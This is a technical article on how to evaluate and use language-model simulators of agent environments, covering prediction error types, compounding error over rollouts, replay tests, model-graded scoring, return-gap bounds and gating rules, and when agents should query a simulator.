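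An average can also mix wrong answers with missing ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 7.3%, but it refused 1,309 items, almost all because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It passed about 37% of the items it answered, though those items may not be typical of the rest. Someone choosing a simulator for a shop would want separate figures for refusals and errors.

### Three kinds of error

An *invented transition* is a result that the action would not produce. In one *EnvSimBench* case, a call requested an analysis of Toyota's shares, and DeepSeek-V3.2 added a complete analysis of Sony's. Models also reject valid calls for false reasons. A call to record three wildlife sightings should have succeeded, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates from within the same minute, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes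 were valid. An agent that relied on these false failures would give up on an action that works.

A prediction can also contain *fields that contradict one another*. In the sign-in check, three models marked the one-time passcode as used but left out the change that records a successful verification. A similar error in the kettle shop would be to add a reservation for two kettles but leave the stock at three. An ordinary program can catch many of these errors without access to the real environment, for example by checking that stock and reservations add up to the number of kettles the shop owns.

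*State drift* is a growing gap between the simulated state and the actual one. In one *GlobeBench* item, the right to approve a request depends on a number the software never displays. Earlier actions set or changed this number 49 times over 720 turns. GPT-6 Astra calculated the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 calculated 262, applied all the later rules correctly to that number, and refused a request it should have allowed. The last step looked sound by itself, so checking the reasoning in that step alone would not have revealed the error.

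Drift happened in that case even though the history was entirely real, without the mistaken predictions that build up in a rollout.

### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability $p$, and that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a rollout of $n$ steps contains no errors is then

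$$P(\text{no errors}) = p^n$$

At 95% accuracy, $0.95^{20}$ is about 0.36, so only 36% of 20-step rollouts are free of errors. At 99% accuracy the figure is 82%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Wang, Todd and colleagues made the same calculation for GPT-4's best score of 59.9% and found that fewer than 1% of ten-step rollouts would be correct. A simulator needs about 99.5% accuracy per step to keep 90% of 20-step rollouts free of errors. Showing that a simulator is even 99% accurate, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 300 test transitions without a mistake.

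A simulator's errors are rarely independent, so its accuracy per step doesn't determine how many rollouts are free of errors. At 95% accuracy, a 20-step rollout contains one error on average. If the errors all fall in the same few rollouts, 5% of rollouts could be wrong at every step and the other 95% entirely correct. Errors cluster like this when some tasks are much harder than others, or when one mistake causes the next. But if the simulator gets exactly one step wrong in every rollout, such as the checkout, no rollout is correct, even though accuracy per step is still 95%. The share of correct rollouts could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%, and finding it requires testing whole rollouts.

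The accuracy figure may also be wrong for the rollout. Testers usually measure it by giving the simulator a real history before each prediction. The history gets longer during a rollout, and the agent may reach situations that the recordings never covered, so accuracy can fall even before the first mistake. After a mistake, the simulator works from a false state and the measured accuracy no longer applies. *Imagine to Act* (2026), which tests a simulator that generates images of app screens, reports that the simulator's quality score fell from 70.7 after one step to 48.8 after ten.

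On the other hand, a simulator's error may not affect whether a solution works. The trained Qwen model in *From Word to World* predicted the exact TextWorld observation 70.6% of the time. If errors were independent, about 3% of ten-step rollouts would be entirely correct. Yet most of the solutions that agents found in that simulator also worked in the real game.

### Replaying simulated successes in the real environment

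Li and colleagues established this with the kind of replay test that Long and colleagues later ran in ALFWorld. They compared the success of the replayed actions with the same agents' success when they worked in the real environment from the start:

$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate in the real environment}}$$

A ratio near 1 means an agent does about as well when it bases its decisions on simulated observations as when it bases them on real ones. With the trained Qwen model as simulator, the average ratio over seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. GPT-4o, for example, succeeded in 29.4% of WebShop tasks directly and 16.5% by replay, a ratio of 0.56. The WebShop ratio was low largely because the simulator could not predict what a search of the shop would return. When the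 researchers started the simulation with real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 1.

The ratio also depends on the agent. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini completed every task in the simulator, but only 69% of its action sequences worked in the real game. The simulator had been trained on recordings of GPT-4o, a stronger agent, and Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's odd choices led to situations those recordings didn't cover. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, they trained one simulator on recordings of GPT-4o alone and another on the same number of recordings from four agents. GPT-4o-mini was not among the four, but its ratio was 0.81 with the mixed recordings and 0.49 with GPT-4o's alone. Recordings used to test fidelity should also include the kinds of mistakes the intended agent makes.

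A simulator can have a good ratio and still make errors, because the ratio only compares two success rates. An agent could solve different tasks in each setting and still score 1. The ratio can even exceed 1, and GPT-4-turbo's reached 1.20 in SciWorld with a simulator based on Llama 3.1. When an agent rarely succeeds, a few tasks can change the ratio a lot. GPT-4o-mini completed only 6% of WebShop tasks directly, so its ratio there is weak evidence of how faithful the simulator is. Comparing the outcomes task by task would avoid most of these problems.

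Replay can expose failures that barely show up in one-step scores. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulating model, Long and colleagues measured average one-step prediction scores across seven environments of 69.5 out of 100 for plain prompting and 75.9 for Trace2Env. In their ALFWorld replays, the consistency ratios were 0.03 for plain prompting and 0.91 for Trace2Env. ALFWorld was not among the seven environments, so the results are not directly comparable, but a six-point gap in one-step scores would hardly lead anyone to expect such a large difference in replay.

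### When one language model grades another

Exact match works poorly for long, varied observations such as search results or the contents of a screen. AgentWorldBench, the benchmark released with *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026, therefore uses a language model, GPT-5.2, as judge. It has 2,170 predictions from seven domains. For text environments, the developers started from the first and last turns of each session and three in between, then kept a random half of the resulting samples. The judge sees the real observation next to the predicted one and grades the prediction on the same five points as in the model's training:

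- *Format:* it follows the conventions of the environment.
- *Factuality:* the facts in it are correct.
- *Consistency:* it agrees with itself and with earlier turns.
- *Realism:* it resembles the environment's usual behaviour.
- *Quality:* it is complete without being too long.

The judge's instructions also separate three kinds of content. The result of a calculation, or a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Details that were already on the machine, such as the version of an installed program, only have to be plausible. Timestamps and process numbers need the right form and a value in a sensible range. This avoids the problem that the sign-in check exposed in *EnvSimBench*. But a high grade doesn't guarantee that a version number is the real one, which could matter to an agent about to install something.

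The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored highest, at 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Web search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82. The scores are average grades, not percentages of correct predictions, so they can't go into the rollout formula.

To check the judge, the developers had three language models grade the same predictions. The three differed in strictness but ranked the simulators almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 (where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the three graded the predictions, but weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because language models can make the same mistakes. The agreement doesn't support the absolute scores, which varied with the grader.

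The narrow lead also calls for some caution because Qwen-AgentWorld, unlike GPT-5.4, was trained for these five grades. On *GlobeBench*, which uses a judge only where code can't do the grading, the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model came 15th out of 20 with 14.5%. The tasks and most of the competing models were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show how much a simulator's ranking can depend on the test.

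A judge that has no reference answer has to work out the correct result itself, and can make the same mistakes as a simulator. Saban and colleagues saw this when they used GPT-5.6 Terra to rate the correct answers in their benchmark, which came from running the software. On nine of 78 items, it rated the correct answer below 4 out of 5 for consistency with the history, although all six human raters had given it full marks. In five of the nine, the judge had recalculated a total, a count or a code and got a different result from the software.

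Their grader for simulators limits the damage by leaving as little as possible to the judge. A program first compares values, order and error types, and settles every case it can. The judge handles only the remaining cases, such as when the outcome of a game is described in different words. On 130 borderline examples, it agreed with the provisional verdict 79% of the time.

Judges do better on simpler questions. In *MCP-Persona*, a language model graded agents' work in small, separate steps, and its grades matched people's on 91.5% of 970 steps. For a simulator of the kettle shop, code should check the stock, the reservations and whether the order succeeded. A judge could then assess the wording of the confirmation, and a person could regrade a sample of its verdicts to measure how often it is wrong.

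## Working out how much simulator error a decision can bear

An agent choosing between two options needs its simulator to rank the better one higher, but doesn't need every prediction to be right. Even a very small error can reverse the ranking, though a large one can also leave it unchanged.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong test

Suppose the kettle shop can send parcels by van or by bike. The van is on time for 50% of deliveries and the bike for 49%. A simulator has the van exactly right but puts the bike at 51%, so an error of two percentage points makes it rank the bike first. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026) uses a case like this to prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse a ranking. Choosing the bike would make only one more parcel in a hundred late, because over a single step a small error can only reverse the ranking of options that are nearly equal.

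Suppose a different simulator gets the tracking number wrong in every prediction, so its exact-match score is zero. It correctly predicts that standard post is on time for 25% of parcels and express for 75%, and the agent using it always picks express. The error does no harm because nothing the shop cares about depends on the tracking number.

The same simulator can also be good enough for one choice and not for another. If the shop adds a courier that is on time for 90% of deliveries, it can still safely rely on the simulator that was wrong about the bike when switching from the van to the courier.

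Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how different simulator errors affect planning in a small grid game where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six affect the best move, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are decorative, such as a colour. The researchers added noise to a perfect simulator and gave each noisy version to the same planning program. Two versions had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the planner reached the goal in 97% of games when all the noise was in the decorative numbers and in 37% when most of it was in the numbers that affect the best move. The researchers then changed the game so that the colour showed which of two goals was safe. With a simulator that was noisy about the colour, success fell from 97% to 82%.

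The planner read only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the other six could not affect it. A language-model agent reads the whole observation, so a mistake in an irrelevant part might still distract it.

Scoring only the relevant numbers doesn't solve the problem either. Among seven simulators that had learned the game from recorded moves, the one with the lowest error on those numbers led the planner to the goal in only 4% of games. Another had learned from random moves, which rarely picked up the key. It predicted the pickup wrongly, and the planner never reached the goal. Its average error didn't reveal this fault because pickups are rare, even though every solution needs one.

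Research on other kinds of simulator provides similar evidence. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper about robots and other physical agents, cites earlier findings that a world model's one-step accuracy is often unrelated to how well an agent performs. In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast events in a strategy game and advise players. Forecasting skill alone was not enough to identify which models gave useful advice.

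### From prediction errors to a gap in return

Zhu and colleagues work out how much error a particular choice can bear. They compare a *reference*, which the agent would follow anyway, with a *candidate* that the simulator favours. Each is a complete way of acting until the task ends, and its *return* is the total reward it collects. The simulator predicts one return and the real environment may deliver another. The gap between them builds up as follows:

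1. Follow the option through the real environment.
2. At each step, take the difference between the real and the simulated reward.
3. Take the difference between the real and the simulated probabilities of the next state, and multiply it by the most that the next state could change the simulated return from there on.
4. Add up these amounts over all the steps.

In symbols, for an option $\pi$ that lasts $H$ steps,

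$$|J(\pi)-\widehat{J}(\pi)| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|r_t-\hat{r}_t| + \mathrm{span}(\widehat{V}_{t+1})\,\mathrm{TV}_t\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the real return, $\widehat{J}$ is the simulated return, and $r_t$ and $\hat{r}_t$ are the real and simulated rewards at step $t$. $\mathrm{TV}_t$, the *transition error*, is the largest difference between the probabilities of any outcome in the environment and in the simulator. If a payment really succeeds 97% of the time and the simulator predicts 99%, the transition error is 0.02. The span is the gap between the best and worst simulated returns from the next step on. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the states and actions that occur when the option is carried out in the real environment.

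Take a task with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a simulator that predicts the rewards exactly, and a transition error of at most 0.02 everywhere. Over five steps, an error in the first transition can affect the four rewards still to come. An error in the next can affect three, then two, then one. The bound is therefore $0.02 \times (4+3+2+1) = 0.2$. For $H$ steps and a transition error of $\epsilon$ it is

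$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\epsilon$$

Over ten steps this comes to $45 \times 0.02 = 0.9$. Doubling the length of the task more than quadruples the bound.

### Accepting a choice only when the margin exceeds the error

Either option's predicted return may be wrong, so the rule subtracts both bounds:

$$\text{real advantage} \;\ge\; \text{predicted advantage} - \text{bound for the candidate} - \text{bound for the reference}$$

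The agent accepts the candidate only if the right-hand side is above zero. Over five steps, the two bounds add up to 0.4. If the simulator predicts an advantage of 0.3, the candidate could be as much as 0.1 worse than the reference, so the agent keeps the reference. A predicted advantage of 0.5 guarantees a real one of at least 0.1. Over ten steps, the predicted advantage has to exceed 1.8, in a task where no option can earn more than 10.

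Leaving out one of the bounds would be unsafe. Suppose one option really earns 0.4 and the other earns 0, but the simulator predicts 0.2 for both. Each prediction is off by only 0.2, but an agent that breaks the tie by choosing the worse option loses 0.4.

A simulator that gives varying answers adds another uncertainty, because the agent has to estimate the predicted advantage from a limited number of simulated runs. Zhu and colleagues subtract an allowance for this too:

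$$T = S - B - \xi$$

$S$ is the estimated advantage, $B$ covers the simulator's error for both options together, and $\xi$ covers the limited number of runs. If $T$ is positive, the agent accepts the candidate. Otherwise the agent rejects it, though this doesn't show that the candidate is worse. If $S$ exceeds $\xi$ by no more than $B$, the candidate looks promising and is worth testing in the real environment. If $S$ is no larger than $\xi$, even the simulated advantage is unclear, and more simulated runs might settle it.

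An agent can also reapply the rule at every step, starting from the real state it has just observed. With two steps left, the bound in the example is only 0.02 per option. Zhu and colleagues prove that such an agent does at least as well on average as one that always follows the reference, although it can do worse in a single run.

*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) provides some evidence that observing the real state again partway through a sequence of actions helps. In a block-pushing task with two image-based simulators, the planner chose between sequences of moves. Giving it the true intermediate state instead of the predicted one cut its average shortfall from the best choice by about a quarter.

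### How conservative the bound is

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) calculates the largest gap that a given transition error can cause. The worst case is an environment that gives the full reward at every step, paired with a simulator that has a small chance at each step of moving to a state that never gives reward again. The table compares that gap with the simpler bound, again for a transition error of 0.02 and exact rewards.

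| Steps | Simple bound per option | True worst case per option | Advantage needed under the simple bound | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.854 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 3.38 | 7.6 | 20 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 49 | 50 |
| 100 | 99 | 56.6 | 198 | 100 |

For short tasks, the simple bound is only slightly larger than the true worst case. At 51 steps or more, the required advantage equals or exceeds the largest possible return, so the rule rejects everything. Using Lobel and Parr's figures instead would raise that limit to about 80 steps.

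The bound is conservative mostly because it assumes that each error can lose all the later reward, and that errors favour the candidate and count against the reference. Real errors are seldom that bad, since many are recoverable or affect both options equally. The simulator that gets every tracking number wrong has a transition error of 1, so the rule would reject all its advice on any task of two or more steps, even though that advice is always right.

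A better formula can't remove much of this caution if only the size of the transition error is known. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, apart from trivial cases, any simulator that doesn't rank all possible strategies exactly as the real environment does will put some pair in the wrong order. This remains true even if only nearly optimal strategies are considered. The paper also gives conditions under which such reversals stay small. For a transition error of 0.02, it rules out cases where one strategy is better by more than 0.5 in reality and the other is better by more than 0.5 in the simulator, but only up to an effective length of about 5.8 steps, for tasks in which later rewards count for less. It proves that this limit is exact, so a longer guarantee needs information about where the errors fall.

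A simulator with a measured accuracy of 98% can still have a transition error of 1 in some situations. Most software gives one definite result, so a definite prediction is either right or completely wrong, and a missing rule makes the error 1 wherever that rule applies. The step-by-step version of the bound can use an average error, but only the average along the path the option actually takes. Recordings of the reference may provide little evidence about that average for an untried candidate.

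The calculation also assumes that the simulator starts from the correct state, which it did not do for the kettle order that failed because of a second customer. A 4% chance that the starting state is stale adds at most $5 \times 0.04 = 0.2$ to the gap for each option over five steps, as much as all the transition errors together.

### Why failures alone cannot show what was at fault

When an agent follows a simulator and fails, wrong predictions may have caused the failure, or the agent may have made a bad choice that better predictions would not have prevented. Zhu and colleagues define the simulator's share of the loss as the extra return the same agent would have earned with a perfect simulator. The rest of the shortfall from the best possible return is the agent's share. They prove that, in general, no number of ordinary runs is enough to separate the two shares.

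The proof uses a two-step task, such as restocking kettles. In the first step, the agent orders from one of three suppliers, A, B or C. In the second, the kettles either arrive in time or don't. The agent compares only A and B, and picks A if they look equal. The simulator predicts that every supplier will be late. In reality, A is always late, C is always on time, and nobody has tried B.

The simulator makes A and B look equal, so the agent orders from A and the kettles are late. If B is really always on time, a perfect simulator would have led the agent to B, and the simulator accounts for the whole loss. If B is always late, a perfect simulator would have changed nothing, and the loss comes from the agent's failure to consider C. If B is on time 40% of the time, the simulator accounts for 40% of the loss.

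The record is the same in every case, an order to A and a late delivery, so more such orders would add no information. Checking the simulator against that record would not help either, because its prediction for A was correct every time. Any method that uses only the record can be wrong by at least half the loss in the worst case, and a method that must choose between the two extreme explanations can do no better than a coin toss.

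The solution is to order from B. One order may not be enough if B is sometimes late, but about 100 would normally be enough to estimate its on-time rate to within ten percentage points. Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on 400 pairs of small artificial worlds that differed only in what one untried action did. Their method identified the cause correctly in 50.25% of cases without trials of that action, and in every case with enough trials.

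Several debugging methods for agents also work by changing something and running the task again. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if a replacement leads to success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose a step again and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. Neither result alone shows whether the agent chose badly or was misled by a bad prediction. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) comes closer, because it keeps the agent's behaviour fixed and looks for the simulator transitions that caused the gap in return. In the restocking case, any of these methods would need a real order to B or an environment that already reproduces B correctly, because replaying the order in the faulty simulator would return the same false prediction.

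### What the checks cost

The number of real trials needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. Suppose the shop knows that the van is on time 50% of the time and the bike either 51% or 49%. It wants at least a 95% chance of switching if the bike is better and at most a 5% chance if it is worse. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound implies that any test meeting both requirements needs at least about 1,650 bike deliveries. If the bike were on time either 60% or 40% of the time, the bound would be only 17.

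Reusing the evidence saves many real trials. In a small artificial task with eight combinations of state and action, one set of 664 real trials supported 200 later decisions. Retesting all eight combinations for every decision would have taken 350,400 trials at the same overall risk of error. The saving lasts only while the environment stays the same. If its transition probabilities may have shifted by up to 0.02 since the tests, the user has to add 0.02 to the transition error.

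Even so, a full guarantee takes a great many trials. For a five-step task in a world with 16 states and four actions, Zhu and colleagues' general formula requires about 63,000 trials of each combination of state and action, or four million in all, to be sure of accepting an advantage of 0.5 at 95% confidence. It requires that many even if the simulator is perfect, and an online shop has far more than 16 states.

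A less strict version of the rule worked well in artificial worlds with 16 states, four actions and tasks of 4, 8 or 12 steps. Over 11,520 decisions, accepting every candidate with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.10% of cases. Requiring the advantage to exceed the estimated error cut this to 0.30%. The strict version sometimes accepted no candidates when there were few trials.

### The tool-use experiment

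Zhu and colleagues also tried the rule on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models had to write correct calls to software tools in three public benchmarks (BFCL v4, API-Bank and NexusRaven). Each model first wrote its own call. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, acting as the simulator, then proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences. The rule, or *gate*, determined which call to keep. A call counted as a success only if the function and all its arguments were right.

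| Success rate (%) | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Llama, always taking the revision | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama with the gate | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 76.4 | 71.3 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3, always taking the revision | 21.9 | 67.5 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3 with the gate | 79.4 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 92.0 |

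Always accepting the revision helped only Llama, and only on API-Bank and NexusRaven. The gate improved both models on all three benchmarks. Its averages of about 92% were well above the 84.6% that GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, scored without a simulator.

The published figures contradict each other, however. The gate accepted 55.6% of Llama's revisions on BFCL v4, where only 22.5% of the revisions were right. Even if the gate had accepted every correct revision, and Llama's own call had been right every time the gate rejected a revision, success could not have exceeded 66.9%, yet the reported figure is 78.1%.

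The problem also affects a simpler rule that Zhu and colleagues tested, which takes the revision whenever the simulator's confidence is at least 0.70. On API-Bank this rule took 99.6% of Llama's revisions and scored 88.6%, while taking all of them scored 66.7%. According to the paper, every rule chose from the same set of revisions, so two rules that differ on 0.4% of requests can't differ by 22 points in success.

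The size of the gate's benefit is therefore uncertain, and so is the average harm from always taking the revision. The confidence rule, which took more than 99% of the revisions overall, averaged 68.7% for Llama and 72.5% for Qwen3, close to what the models scored alone. There is stronger evidence of harm on BFCL v4, where the confidence rule scored about 35% with both models, compared with 69% and 76% without the simulator.

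### How far the experiment meets the theorem's assumptions

The theorem bounds the gap in return over a sequence of steps. The tool-use experiment compares one call with another and scores each against a reference answer, so it doesn't test how errors build up across steps. Its scores also depend on both the simulator's proposals and its predictions, so a poor revision lowers the score even if the simulator would have predicted the result of the model's own call perfectly.

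The error allowance $B$ is also derived differently, from errors in the predicted advantage rather than transition errors, which nobody measured. The researchers set aside 20% of the requests, for which they knew the right answers, and recorded how far the predicted advantage was from the actual difference in score. They set $B$ high enough to cover most of these errors and adjusted it for each new request using signs of unreliability, such as low confidence or disagreement between repeated answers.

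This method, called conformal calibration, makes no assumptions about how the simulator works, but it requires new requests to resemble the ones set aside. A new tool, a new version of the simulator or a different agent would require recalibration.

The gate needs no new trials in the real environment when it makes a decision, but it does require the labelled requests and several simulator evaluations for each new request. Zhu and colleagues don't give the number of evaluations or the error rates they allowed for. By their formula, if scores range from −1 to 1 and the allowed error rate is 5%, it would take 24 evaluations per request to bring $\xi$ down to 0.5. Even then, the gate would reject any revision with a predicted advantage of 0.5 or less.

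The calibrated guarantee also limits errors as a share of all requests, rather than of accepted revisions. Suppose the allowed error rates add up to 10%. Then the gate should accept a revision that brings no improvement on at most 10% of all requests. The gate accepted 57.6% of Llama's revisions on average, so up to 17% of the accepted revisions could bring no improvement. A gate that accepted only 10% of revisions could be wrong about every one and still meet the guarantee.

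## Using the simulator during a task

During a task, an agent has to decide when to query the simulator, which actions to try in it, how far to trust the answer, and when to go back to the real state. The acceptance rule in the previous section only helps the agent decide how far to trust the answer. An agent can make the other three decisions badly even when every prediction is right.

### An exact simulator that seldom helped

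In January 2026, Qian and colleagues tested nine models that accept both images and text. Four of the tasks were interactive: crossing a frozen lake without falling in (FrozenLake), finding a place from a first-person view (Navigation), moving objects with a robot arm (PrimitiveSkill), and pushing boxes onto marked squares (Sokoban). The rest were four sets of questions about pictures, mostly about where objects are and how they would move.

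The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, they did not tell the model that a simulator existed. In the second, the model could use the simulator but did not have to. In the third, which covered only the interactive tasks, it had to simulate each action before taking it.

For the interactive tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment at the moment of the query. Its predictions were therefore correct, and any loss in performance had to come from how the agents used it. The scene in a photograph can't be copied this way, so for the picture questions a video generator, Wan2.1, generated the views the model requested, sometimes with visible flaws.

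The table gives the results for the interactive tasks.

| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success rate, simulator hidden | Success rate, simulator optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
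| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available. The usage rates imply 684 episodes per model. At that sample size, chance can produce differences of up to about five percentage points. GPT-5's one-point gain could easily be chance, but Llama-4-Maverick's eight-point loss is too large for chance to explain.

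GPT-5's average combines gains and losses. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89 in FrozenLake and from 0.06 to 0.14 in Sokoban, but fell slightly in Navigation. In FrozenLake and Sokoban, one wrong move can ruin the attempt. Each of these two games had only 64 episodes, though, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate fell 16 points in FrozenLake.

Some of the losses may come from the turn limit, which counts simulated steps as well as real ones. A designer could avoid this by giving simulated steps a separate limit.

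On the picture questions, no model's average accuracy changed by more than one point, mainly because most models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 never called it, and the other GPT and Qwen models called it on fewer than 10% of questions. GPT-5's scores still changed by a point on each of the four sets, so a change of that size is not evidence that the simulator had an effect. The two Llama models used the simulator on more than a third of the questions, but their accuracy did not improve on average.

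The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the results are for models at least a generation behind those of late 2026. The researchers left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost.

### When to ask

Episodes with more simulator calls tended to end in failure. Qian and colleagues take the extra calls as a sign that agents were confused and asked again instead of using the answers they already had. But a hard episode could cause both the calls and the failure, so this pattern alone doesn't show that calling the simulator does harm.

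The compulsory condition is better evidence because the researchers decided when the agent would simulate. Average success fell on all four interactive tasks, and by more than with optional access. In the transcripts, agents repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress.

Many systems require the agent to simulate. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) criticises earlier planners for simulating at every decision without letting the agent skip it. *Tycho* (2026) cites earlier evidence that planning before every action can waste computation and lower performance on long tasks.

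A query is worth making if different answers would lead to different actions. Simulating a stock lookup in the kettle shop is pointless, because the real lookup changes nothing and gives the true answer. Simulating a reservation makes sense if it might trigger an automatic purchase from a supplier, or if the agent has to choose between two warehouses. The surrounding program can apply much of this policy without relying on the agent's judgement. It can send read-only commands straight to the real environment, offer the simulator for actions that are hard to undo, and require a decision after a fixed number of queries. (The next section covers simulation as a safety check.)

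### Newer models with less reliable simulators

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, tested GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller open model, Gemma-4-26B, on the text games ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. After the agent drafted an action, the program automatically queried the simulator, which predicted the result. The agent then chose again after seeing the prediction. The same language model served as agent and simulator, so the predictions could be wrong.

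With GPT-5.4-mini, two existing simulator designs lowered the success rate in all four combinations of game and agent design. In one combination, success in ALFWorld fell from 49.3% without a simulator to 41.8% with one design and 38.8% with the other. Zhang and colleagues' own simulator learns from its mistakes as it goes and withholds low-confidence predictions. With it, GPT-5.4-mini did better than with no simulator in two of the four combinations and worse in the other two, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Gemma-4-26B, the weaker agent, gained in all four, by 1.5 to 7.8 points.

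A smaller experiment tested the effect of prediction quality separately from the model's decision to ask for a prediction. The researchers gave Gemma-4-26B perfect predictions, noisy ones or none, and counted how often its next action matched a teacher's. It matched the teacher more often with perfect predictions than with none, and less often with noisy ones. So at least one model can use a correct prediction when the program supplies it at the right moment, although matching a teacher's next action is an easier test than finishing a task.

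*Agentic World Modeling* reports a more favourable result for MCP-Cosmos, which has agents simulate tool calls and refine their plans before acting. Across more than twenty tasks, MCP-Cosmos raised the share of successful tool calls and made their parameters more accurate.

### What to ask

Agents in Qian and colleagues' study often used the simulator for a *confirmation query*, meaning they formed one guess and simulated only that. This can catch an implausible guess, but it can also make the agent more confident in a wrong one.

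On the picture questions, the wording of the prompt could cause the problem. Suppose a model wrongly infers that a chair stands behind a table, and prompts the video generator to show the camera moving around a table with a chair behind it. The generator draws the chair because the prompt includes it, and the model then treats the picture as evidence for its guess.

An exact simulator can't produce false support in this way, but a confirmation query can still miss a better option. The kettle agent might simulate sending an order from the northern warehouse and correctly learn that it will arrive on Friday, without learning that the southern warehouse could deliver it on Thursday.

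Qian and colleagues propose simulating several rival guesses and choosing the one whose predicted signs best match what the agent actually observes. Suppose the shop refuses a reservation without giving a reason. The agent could proceed as follows:

1. It lists several explanations, such as too little stock, a failed payment service and a block on the customer's account.
2. For each explanation, it predicts what a stock lookup, a payment test and an account lookup would show.
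3. It picks a check whose result would differ between the explanations.
4. It runs that check in the real shop and drops the explanations that don't fit.

To choose between actions, the agent should simulate each one from the same real state and compare the results on the same measure, such as delivery date or total cost. It helps if the program runs these simulations outside the agent's history and returns only a short comparison, because otherwise several simulated outcomes accumulate in the context.

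Qian and colleagues did not test the proposal. Considering three options at each step gives 81 possible sequences over four steps. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes a trade-off between shallow lookahead, which takes little computation but misses later consequences, and deep search, which takes exponentially more computation as depth increases. Picking the best of many predictions also favours options the simulator overrates, so an agent that compares more options needs a larger margin before acting on the top-rated one.

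Sometimes an agent should query the simulator about the current state instead of a future one. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulator that can also estimate how uncertain the current state is. If the estimate for stock ranges from one to three, the agent should look up the stock before it simulates anything.

### How far to trust the answer

Zhang and colleagues' filter uses the probabilities that the simulating model gave to the words it wrote. For a prediction of $n$ tokens, the confidence is

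$$q = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given everything before it. The agent sees the prediction only if $q$ reaches a set threshold. Adding the filter raised success in all eight combinations of model, game and agent design. It can still pass a wrong prediction that the model made confidently, and some commercial models don't reveal these probabilities.

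Another approach is to train the agent to judge its own forecasts. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, October 2026) does this with coding agents, which edit software and run tests. Before every action, the model writes a one-sentence summary of the situation, a forecast of whether the next check will pass and the command will finish cleanly, and either "trust" or "abstain". It carries out the action either way, and the real result shows whether the forecast was right. The forecasts come from the agent rather than an external simulator, but the training method addresses the same problem of knowing when to trust a forecast.

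The reward makes careless trust expensive. On actions whose checks give a clear result, the model gains $\alpha$ for trusting a correct forecast and loses $\gamma$ for trusting a wrong one. If a forecast has probability $p$ of being right, trusting it earns $p\alpha-(1-p)\gamma$ on average. Ge and colleagues choose a target accuracy $q^*$ and set

$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha\,q^*}{1-q^*}$$

which makes the average positive only when $p$ is above $q^*$. With a target of 80%, for example, a wrong forecast costs four times what a right one earns. Abstaining has a small fixed cost, so that the model can't avoid all risk by never committing itself.

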